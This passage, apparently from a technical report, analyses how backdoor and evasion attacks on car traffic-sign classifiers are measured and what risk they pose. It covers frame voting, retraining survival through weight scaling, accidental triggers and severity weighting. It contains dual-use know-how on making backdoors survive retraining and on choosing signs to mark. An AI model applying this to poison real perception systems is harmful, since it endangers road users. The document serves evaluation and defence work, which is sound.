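| Basketball | Distance | 53.69% | 96.01% | 98.01% | 86.67% | 40.50% | 74.98% |

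The two triggers would have scored almost the same in a test from straight ahead, although their averages over all angles differ by 25 points. This may be partly because a flat pattern viewed at 15° appears only about a quarter of its full width, while a ball looks equally wide from every side. A sticker on a sign would also look narrower at that angle, but so would the sign, which would make the sign itself harder for the classifier to recognise.

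Moving closer does not always help the attacker. Both triggers did worse at the first distance than at the second. One evasion test in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* also had low success rates at 5 m and higher ones at 10 to 20 m. Testing at a single distance, even a short one, is therefore not enough to establish the attacker's best case.

Zhang and colleagues define each rate as a fraction of 100 frames, which cannot produce a rate such as 16.62%. The reported rates are presumably averages over repeated recordings or some other unit. Even so, 100 consecutive frames from one position are close to a single observation.

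Some physical triggers lose little effectiveness with distance. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes a backdoor in object detectors that responds to how objects are arranged in a scene. The attack's success rate was near 100% in four test videos and about 5% lower in two others with longer distances and more extreme angles. The arrangement of large objects stays visible at distances where a small patch would blur.

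Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, tested a network that finds lane markings, which is also a different task from classifying signs. They took 100 photographs with traffic cones as triggers, at four closed-road sites by day and night, and report a success rate of 57%. In the corresponding digital test the rate was 74.19%, but the trigger was a patch of mud, so the 17-point difference does not measure the effect of the camera alone. For this type of attack, they count the points along each lane that end up within 20 pixels of the intended position, so a photograph can be a partial success and the 57% may not mean 57 photographs.

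Sign detectors add another difficulty, because they can report two classes for one object. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, tested an older attack on everyday objects with digital triggers. One detector reported the target class for 99.45% of triggered objects, but still reported the true class for 75.94% of them. The attack success rate alone would not show this. Dunnett and colleagues also criticise earlier work for testing triggers of one fixed size or in one fixed position, and note that backdoors trained with computer-drawn triggers often respond poorly to real ones. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, studied that problem with real signs and demonstrated attacks in which a detector mistook give-way and 80 km/h signs for 110 km/h signs.

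### Success per frame and success per encounter

A car photographs a sign many times as it approaches. An encounter is one complete approach to one sign, and the attack succeeds in an encounter if the system's final reading is the target class. That depends on how the system combines the frames. Suppose it uses 30 frames and accepts a class that wins more than half of them. If each frame succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that the attack wins at least 16 frames is

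Σ C(30, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(30 − *k*), over *k* = 16 to 30

where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of 30. With *p* = 60% the result is 82%, and with *p* = 40% it is 10%. The vote makes a fairly strong attack stronger and a fairly weak one weaker.

Real frames are not independent. At 50 km/h and 25 frames per second, a car moves only 56 cm between frames, so the light, the angle and the sticker hardly change. If all 30 frames always succeed or fail together, the vote makes no difference and the encounter rates stay at 60% and 40%. The table shows how much the result depends on both the correlation and the rule:

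| Success per frame | At least one of 30 independent frames | Majority of 30 independent frames | All 30 independent frames | Any of these rules, frames fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 10% |
| 40% | Almost 100% | 10% | Almost 0% | 40% |
| 60% | Almost 100% | 82% | Almost 0% | 60% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 4% | 90% |

Real results can fall outside the range between the independent and fully correlated cases, because success also depends on the camera's distance from the sign. Suppose each approach has 30 frames, and the trigger is too small to work in the first 12 but always works in the last 18. The success rate per frame is 60%, but the attack succeeds in every majority vote. If the trigger works only in the last 12 frames, the rate per frame is 40% and the attack fails in every majority vote, although a system that relied on the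 final frame would be wrong every time. An average over frames does not show which frames the attack succeeded in, so evaluators should keep the results in frame order.

The uncertainty should also be calculated from encounters. If an attack succeeds in 12 of 20 encounters with different signs, the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%, whereas treating the 600 frames from those encounters as independent would give 60% plus or minus four points.

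GTSRB can provide a first estimate of attack success without a camera. An evaluator can add the trigger to every image in tracks held out from the training set, then apply a voting rule to each track. The evaluator should scale the trigger with the sign, as if it were a real sticker, and add it before resizing the images. The estimate doesn't account for changes in light or errors by the detector.

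### What a sound physical test would report

The test should separate the effect of image size from that of real light and materials. The evaluator can photograph each sign without a trigger and make two digital versions, one with the patch added after cropping and resizing, and one with a patch of the correct physical size added to the full photograph before those steps. The evaluator then attaches a real patch to the sign and photographs it again from the same position. The difference in attack success rate between the two digital versions shows the effect of scale, cropping and resizing. Any further drop with the real patch comes from the materials, the light and the camera.

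A report on such a test should include:

- **Signs:** the number of different signs, their classes and widths, and the size of the trigger in millimetres. Even if the attack never fails, it takes 29 signs to show with 95% confidence that it works on more than 90% of such signs, and 59 to show more than 95%.
- **Camera positions:** every distance and angle, with the width of the sign in pixels, so that readers can compare the results with a different camera.
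- **Light:** the level at the sign in lux, and whether the sign was in direct sun.
- **Controls:** results for the bare sign, the trigger and a similar mark of another colour, each on a poisoned and an unpoisoned network.
- **Missed signs:** how often the detector failed to find the sign. If it finds 80% of the marked signs and the classifier assigns 90% of those to the target, the success rate per photograph is 72%.
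- **Failed conditions:** a result for every planned combination of distance, angle and light, including those in which the trigger was not visible.
- **Encounters:** the number of complete approaches, the success rate per approach and the rule for combining frames, which the evaluator should choose before the test.

The evaluator should also run the test on a closed road, as Yuan and colleagues did, and remove the trigger when finished. Gu and colleagues made sure no cars were nearby when they photographed their stop sign, and took the Post-it note off afterwards.

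## From a success rate to risk on the road

An attack success rate estimates how often a network with a backdoor misreads a sign that carries the trigger. Risk on the road also depends on how likely it is that the network has a backdoor and the sign carries the trigger, and on what the car does after a misreading, so a 90% success rate does not mean that nine in ten attacks cause an accident.

### The chain from poisoned data to harm

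For one encounter between a car and a sign, the probability of harm is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(harm) = P(*E*) × P(*S* | *E*) × P(*T* | *E*, *S*) × P(*M* | *E*, *S*, *T*) × P(*A* | *E*, *S*, *T*, *M*) × P(*H* | *E*, *S*, *T*, *M*, *A*)

The table explains the letters. Its figures are illustrative and estimate nothing about any real manufacturer.

| Event | Meaning | Illustrative probability, given the events above |
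|---|---|---|
| *E* | Poison enters the training data or a downloaded model | 1 in 100 |
| *S* | The backdoor survives later training and checks | 1 in 2 |
| *T* | The sign carries the trigger | 1 in 100,000 |
| *M* | The system reads the sign as the target class | 9 in 10 |
| *A* | The car or its driver acts on the wrong reading | 1 in 5 |
| *H* | The action causes harm | 1 in 20 |

The product is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one harmful event in 2.2 billion encounters. Attack success rate helps estimate only *M*, and researchers usually measure it on single digital images rather than over a vehicle's complete approach to a sign.

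Every car from the manufacturer runs the same model, so there is a 99.5% chance that no car has the backdoor and a 0.5% chance that they all do. If they all do, and together they pass a billion signs a year, the expected number of harmful events is 90 a year. The average over both cases, 0.45 a year, is therefore misleading.

In the same example, raising the attack's success rate from 90% to 99% would increase the risk by only a tenth, though it would look impressive in a results table. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty about the share of signs that would carry a trigger, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten, or perhaps a thousand.

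The chain does not count errors on signs with no trigger. If poisoning has made the classifier less accurate on one class, as the bomb-trigger attack did with American speed-limit signs, the car will also misread some ordinary signs of that class.

### How poison could get in

Data suppliers, labellers, outside trainers and the manufacturer's own staff could each poison a classifier. If the manufacturer starts from a downloaded model, whoever made that model or hosts the file could also poison the classifier.

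Gu and colleagues examined the last of these routes in the Caffe Model Zoo, a public collection that then listed 39 trained models. An attacker could have edited the page that listed them, broken into a server that stored the files, or replaced a file during an unencrypted download. Users can detect the last two attacks if the listing gives a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes when the file does. Gu and colleagues found 22 entries with no hash. Another model's hash did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on that model mentioned the mismatch.

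The mismatch was probably accidental. Gu and colleagues suspect that the model's author updated the file but forgot to update the hash. So the survey shows that tampering could have gone unnoticed, but it does not document any. It also covers a research collection from years ago, and a car manufacturer may control its suppliers much more strictly.

In the experiments on sign classifiers, the researchers poisoned their own models. Their results cannot show how often an outsider has poisoned a manufacturer's model, so P(*E*) has no measured value. An absence of known cases would be only mildly reassuring, because a backdoored model passes ordinary accuracy tests and someone investigating one misread sign might have no reason to suspect the training data.

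### Surviving later training

A manufacturer that downloads a model will normally retrain it on the signs it needs to recognize, which may weaken any backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained their network for American signs on Swedish ones. They kept the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and trained new final layers on clean images.

The resulting network misclassified more triggered signs than a Swedish network without the backdoor, but it was slightly more accurate on clean signs, so accuracy on clean signs did not reveal the backdoor. The loss of accuracy on triggered signs is not an attack success rate for a chosen target, so it cannot be used as P(*M*) in a targeted attack.

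The attacker can make more of the backdoor survive. Before the retraining, Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the American network's trigger-detecting neurons:

| Swedish network | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| From an unpoisoned American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the poisoned network, weights unchanged | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Weights × 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
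| Weights × 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Weights × 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% |
| Weights × 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

With a factor of 20, accuracy was 25 points lower than the honest network's on triggered signs and 4.4 points lower on clean signs. A customer who knew what accuracy an honest network achieves might notice the 4.4-point gap. Raising the factor from 50 to 100 gained the attacker little, because accuracy on triggered and clean signs fell by about the same amount.

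*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a backdoor designed to survive retraining. It calls the downloaded network the teacher and the customer's retrained version the student. An ordinary backdoor connects the trigger to an output class, but the student gets a new output layer. This backdoor instead connects the trigger to the internal features that the network computes for the target sign, which does not need to be one of the teacher's classes. When the customer adds the sign and trains the final layers, this training links those features to the target class, and the trigger starts to work.

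The teacher model had learned the 43 GTSRB classes, and the student model learned 17 classes of American signs by retraining only the last two of eight layers. The attack succeeded 100% of the time when 16 phone photographs of American stop signs defined the target, and 67.1% of the time on average with one photograph. In a related test that took its target images from an existing dataset, the student of the backdoored teacher had a clean accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 84.7% for a student of a clean teacher.

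There are three reasons for caution about the 100%. German stop signs look almost the same as American ones, so a teacher trained on GTSRB already knew most of the relevant features. The phone photographs helped plant the backdoor, but the test images appear to have been GTSRB photographs with a digital trigger. The trigger was also an optimised pattern, which might affect even an unpoisoned network. Yao and colleagues report the accuracy of students with clean teachers, but not how often the trigger fools those students. They did try 100 random patterns as triggers, and these succeeded less than 20% of the time.

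Survival also depends on how much of the network the customer retrains. In a face-recognition test, Yao and colleagues planted the backdoor in the 14th of 16 layers. Retraining any earlier layer cut the backdoor's success rate to 0%, but retraining more layers also lowered clean accuracy, because the customer had limited data. A manufacturer with millions of its own photographs could probably retrain every layer without losing much accuracy. One with only a few thousand would be more exposed. P(*S* | *E*) could therefore be close to 0 for one manufacturer and close to 1 for another, even if both downloaded the same model.

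### Marks that nobody meant as triggers

The trigger need not come from an attacker. A sticker, a patch of dirt or a shadow may resemble it closely enough to set off the backdoor. The accidental activation rate can be defined over signs that carry such ordinary marks and do not belong to the target class:

accidental activation rate = (share that the poisoned network assigns to the target) − (share that an unpoisoned network assigns to the target)

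The subtraction removes errors that the marks would cause anyway.

A trigger that works reliably outdoors may also be easy to set off by accident. Reif and colleagues trained their network with varied yellow patches, which made it respond to a real sticker but also makes it more likely to respond to a yellow sticker that someone else put on a sign. They note that coloured stickers are common on traffic signs, but do not estimate how many signs have a yellow one.

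The network classified clean priority-road signs correctly even though they are themselves yellow, presumably because it had seen many of them in training with the right label. An attacker can get the same effect deliberately. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes a backdoor in driving software whose trigger is a particular pattern of movement by nearby vehicles. The training data also includes similar movements paired with normal driving, so that only the exact pattern sets off the backdoor.

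Other attackers use everyday objects as triggers. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, calls these semantic triggers and gives clothing colour and background objects as examples. The lane-detection attack by Liao and colleagues used mud and traffic cones, so a road crew could activate the backdoor without knowing it existed.

Even a network with no backdoor can have weaknesses of this kind. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports a search for patterns that pushed an unpoisoned GTSRB network towards one class. The most effective pattern made the network assign 73.66% of images to class 38, "keep right", and a repair reduced this to 0.26%. But that pattern came from a computer search, and ordinary dirt is unlikely to match it.

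Standard reports omit accidental activation partly because they measure whether an attack achieves the attacker's aims, and partly because GTSRB has no labels for stickers, dirt or shadows. Clean accuracy will not reveal it either. If one sign in 1,000 has a mark that could activate the backdoor, there is a 66% chance that none of the 421 physical signs in the test set has one (0.999^421).

Such marks could still matter to a large fleet. Suppose one sign in 1,000 has a mark that resembles the trigger, and the backdoor responds to half of them. A fleet that passes a billion signs a year would then misread 500,000 of them by accident, compared with only 9,000 misreadings from deliberate triggers in the earlier example. Someone investigating that many errors would probably discover the backdoor, which gives an attacker a reason to choose a rarer trigger.

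Measuring the rate would require photographs of signs with ordinary marks, and both a poisoned and an unpoisoned network to test them on. An easier first test would be to digitally add marks that resemble the trigger, such as its shape in other colours or its colour in other shapes. This would show how closely a mark must match the trigger to activate the backdoor, but not how often similar marks occur on real roads.

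### What the car does with a wrong reading

The best evidence about complete systems comes from evasion attacks, which need no poisoned training data. Wang and colleagues tested three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, on four recent cars from leading brands. In the original papers, these methods worked on other academic models 51.6% of the time on average. On the cars, 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack failed in every run, and the other two succeeded in every run, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car.

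The cars' memory may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory, so once they have recognised a sign, hiding it for the rest of the approach has no effect.

To model this, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into *n* stretches and measure the average success per frame, *f_i*, in each one. Let *m* be the number of separate chances the system has to memorise a sign. This is the detection distance divided by the distance the car travels in the time it takes to memorise one. The success rates for the whole approach are then

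- hiding a real sign = Π *f_i*^(*m*/*n*)
- making a false sign appear = 1 − Π (1 − *f_i*)^(*m*/*n*)

where Π multiplies over the stretches. If *f_i* is 50% throughout and *m* is 5, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and making a false sign appear succeeds 96.9% of the time. The formulas treat the chances as independent, which exaggerates the contrast if frames tend to succeed or fail together.

Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results of the hiding attacks on the models they were designed for:

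| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB also has a version that makes a false stop sign appear. With memory, its estimated success rate was 87.6%, almost twice that of the hiding version.

A backdoor that turns "stop" into "120 km/h" succeeds only if the car registers the false limit at least once and never registers the stop sign. If the trigger is too small to see at first, the car may read "stop" at a distance and store it, then read "120 km/h" at close range. Wang and colleagues did not test what a car does with two conflicting readings of one sign, so neither formula covers this case.

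The 6.67% is also a poor estimate of how a backdoor would perform. Wang and colleagues computed their patterns on public models and hoped they would transfer to the cars' unknown ones. A backdoor would already be in the car's own classifier, so it would not have to transfer. Evasion results vary widely even when the patterns do not have to transfer. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) moved a camera towards printed stop signs bearing conspicuous patterns. The success rates on three networks trained on GTSRB were 4.62%, 39.14% and 100%.

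Other tests on commercial cars, also limited to evasion, were more successful. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, two commercial cars accepted disguised images as traffic signs in 97% of runs. These attacks made the cars detect false signs, which memory makes easier.

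The second of these studies also simulated what a self-driving car would do. The car stopped for the new attack's false stop sign in all ten runs, but never for the false stop signs from three earlier attacks. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to distance, since the car recognised the signs from the earlier attacks too late to react.

A car whose map stores the speed limit for each road could reject some misreadings, such as 120 km/h on a residential street. The map would be less useful if the classifier read an 80 km/h sign as 70, because both limits are plausible, or if roadworks had made the stored limit out of date.

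A driver may also correct the error. Most people would recognise a stop sign with a yellow square on it, and if the car only displays signs, the only result may be a wrong icon on the dashboard. A car that brakes or accelerates by itself gives the driver less time to intervene. In the tests on commercial cars, the researchers judged success by what appeared on the display, so they did not measure whether drivers would correct the error in time.

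### Weighting errors by severity

Attack success rate counts an 80 km/h sign read as 70 the same as a stop sign read as 120. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, assigned every possible confusion between GTSRB classes to one of three risk levels. Level 0 poses no safety risk and scores 0 points, level 1 has minor effects and scores 1, and level 2 could cause a serious accident and scores 10. Reading 80 as 70 is level 1, and reading "stop" as 120 is level 2.

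These scores can be turned into a severity-weighted rate for triggered images. Let *w*(*y*, *k*) be the score for reading a sign of class *y* as class *k*, with zero for a correct reading, and let *w*_max be the highest score. As before, *T′* is the set of test images that receive the trigger. Then

severity-weighted rate = Σ *w*(*y*, *f*(*G*(*x*))) ÷ (|*T′*| × *w*_max)

The rate is 0 if every error is harmless and 1 if every image produces the worst kind of error.

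Two hypothetical attacks each have a success rate of 90%. Under the first, the network classifies 567 of the 630 test images of 80 km/h signs as 70 km/h signs, 13 as 120 km/h signs (level 2), and 50 correctly. Under the second, it classifies 243 of the 270 stop-sign images as 120 km/h signs, seven as the general danger sign (level 0), and 20 correctly.

- 80 read as 70: (567 × 1 + 13 × 10) ÷ (630 × 10) = 11.1%
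- stop read as 120: (243 × 10 + 7 × 0) ÷ (270 × 10) = 90.0%

In the first attack, the 13 stray images contribute almost a fifth of the total, although they are not counted in the attack success rate. Like the attack success rate, the severity-weighted rate needs to be compared with a baseline from an unpoisoned network.

The size of the gap between the two attacks depends on the scores:

| Scores for levels 0, 1 and 2 | 80 read as 70 | Stop read as 120 | Ratio |
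|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 32.1% | 90.0% | 2.8 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 11.1% | 90.0% | 8.1 |
| 0, 1, 100 | 3.0% | 90.0% | 30.4 |

Accounting for severity can also change how networks rank in real results. Gao and colleagues ran a digital evasion attack on half of the GTSRB test set. A VGG16 network classified 56.77% of the altered images correctly, slightly more than the 55.47% for an EfficientNetB0 network, but VGG16 made 195 level-2 errors and EfficientNetB0 made 118. EfficientNetB0 scored higher on their safety score, which is derived from the severity points, with 70.2% against 64.5% for VGG16.

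Gao and colleagues set the weights by their own judgement, and their choices are open to dispute. They rated a stop sign misread as a general danger sign at level 0, although a car that made this mistake might drive into a junction without stopping. They also left out the chance of detecting a failure before it does harm, which this type of analysis usually includes. They reasoned that the system works in real time, but the omission means the analysis doesn't account for an attentive driver catching the mistake.

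In *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023) estimated the cost of mistaking each of ten GTSRB signs for another. They based the costs, in thousands of euros, on likely fines and vehicle damage, and described them as specific to the user. These estimates might be useful to a fleet owner, but they don't measure injuries to pedestrians.

In addition to the average cost, they used conditional value at risk, which is the mean cost of the worst outcomes. Suppose one error always costs €5,000, while another costs nothing 95% of the time and €100,000 the other 5%. Both cost €5,000 on average, but the average over the worst 5% of outcomes is €5,000 for the first and €100,000 for the second. A regulator worried about rare disasters would treat these errors very differently.

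GTSRB also lacks an output for missing a sign altogether, which may be the error that matters most. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) proposes weights for road scenes that give the highest penalty to mistaking a pedestrian for background. The equivalent error for signs is missing a stop sign.

No set of weights will suit a motorway and a school street equally well. With the full table of predictions, a manufacturer, an insurer or a safety authority could each apply its own weights. *Isolate Trigger* more simply recommends protecting against the most dangerous confusions first, such as a sign that forbids entry being read as one that permits it.

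### When one success is enough

For most encounters, the success rate overstates the danger, because the other links in the chain are weak. It can understate the danger when an attacker needs only one success and many cars pass the same sign. With the illustrative values for *A* and *H*, a triggered encounter causes harm with probability *q* = *s* × 1/5 × 1/20, where *s* is the success rate per encounter. If *N* backdoored cars pass the sign, the chance of at least one harmful event is

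1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

| Success rate per encounter | 10 cars | 100 cars | 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.6% | 59.5% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |

Even a defence that cut the success rate from 90% to 5% would leave a 39% chance of harm at a junction that 1,000 of these cars pass.

The calculation assumes that the trigger works or fails on each car independently, but the cars would all run the same software and photograph the same mark on the same sign. A 5% success rate might mean that the trigger works on every car at one sign in twenty and on no car at the rest. For a sign chosen at random, this makes harm less likely than the table suggests. But an attacker with a copy of the model could find a sign where the trigger works and mark that one, and the success rate there would be close to 100%.
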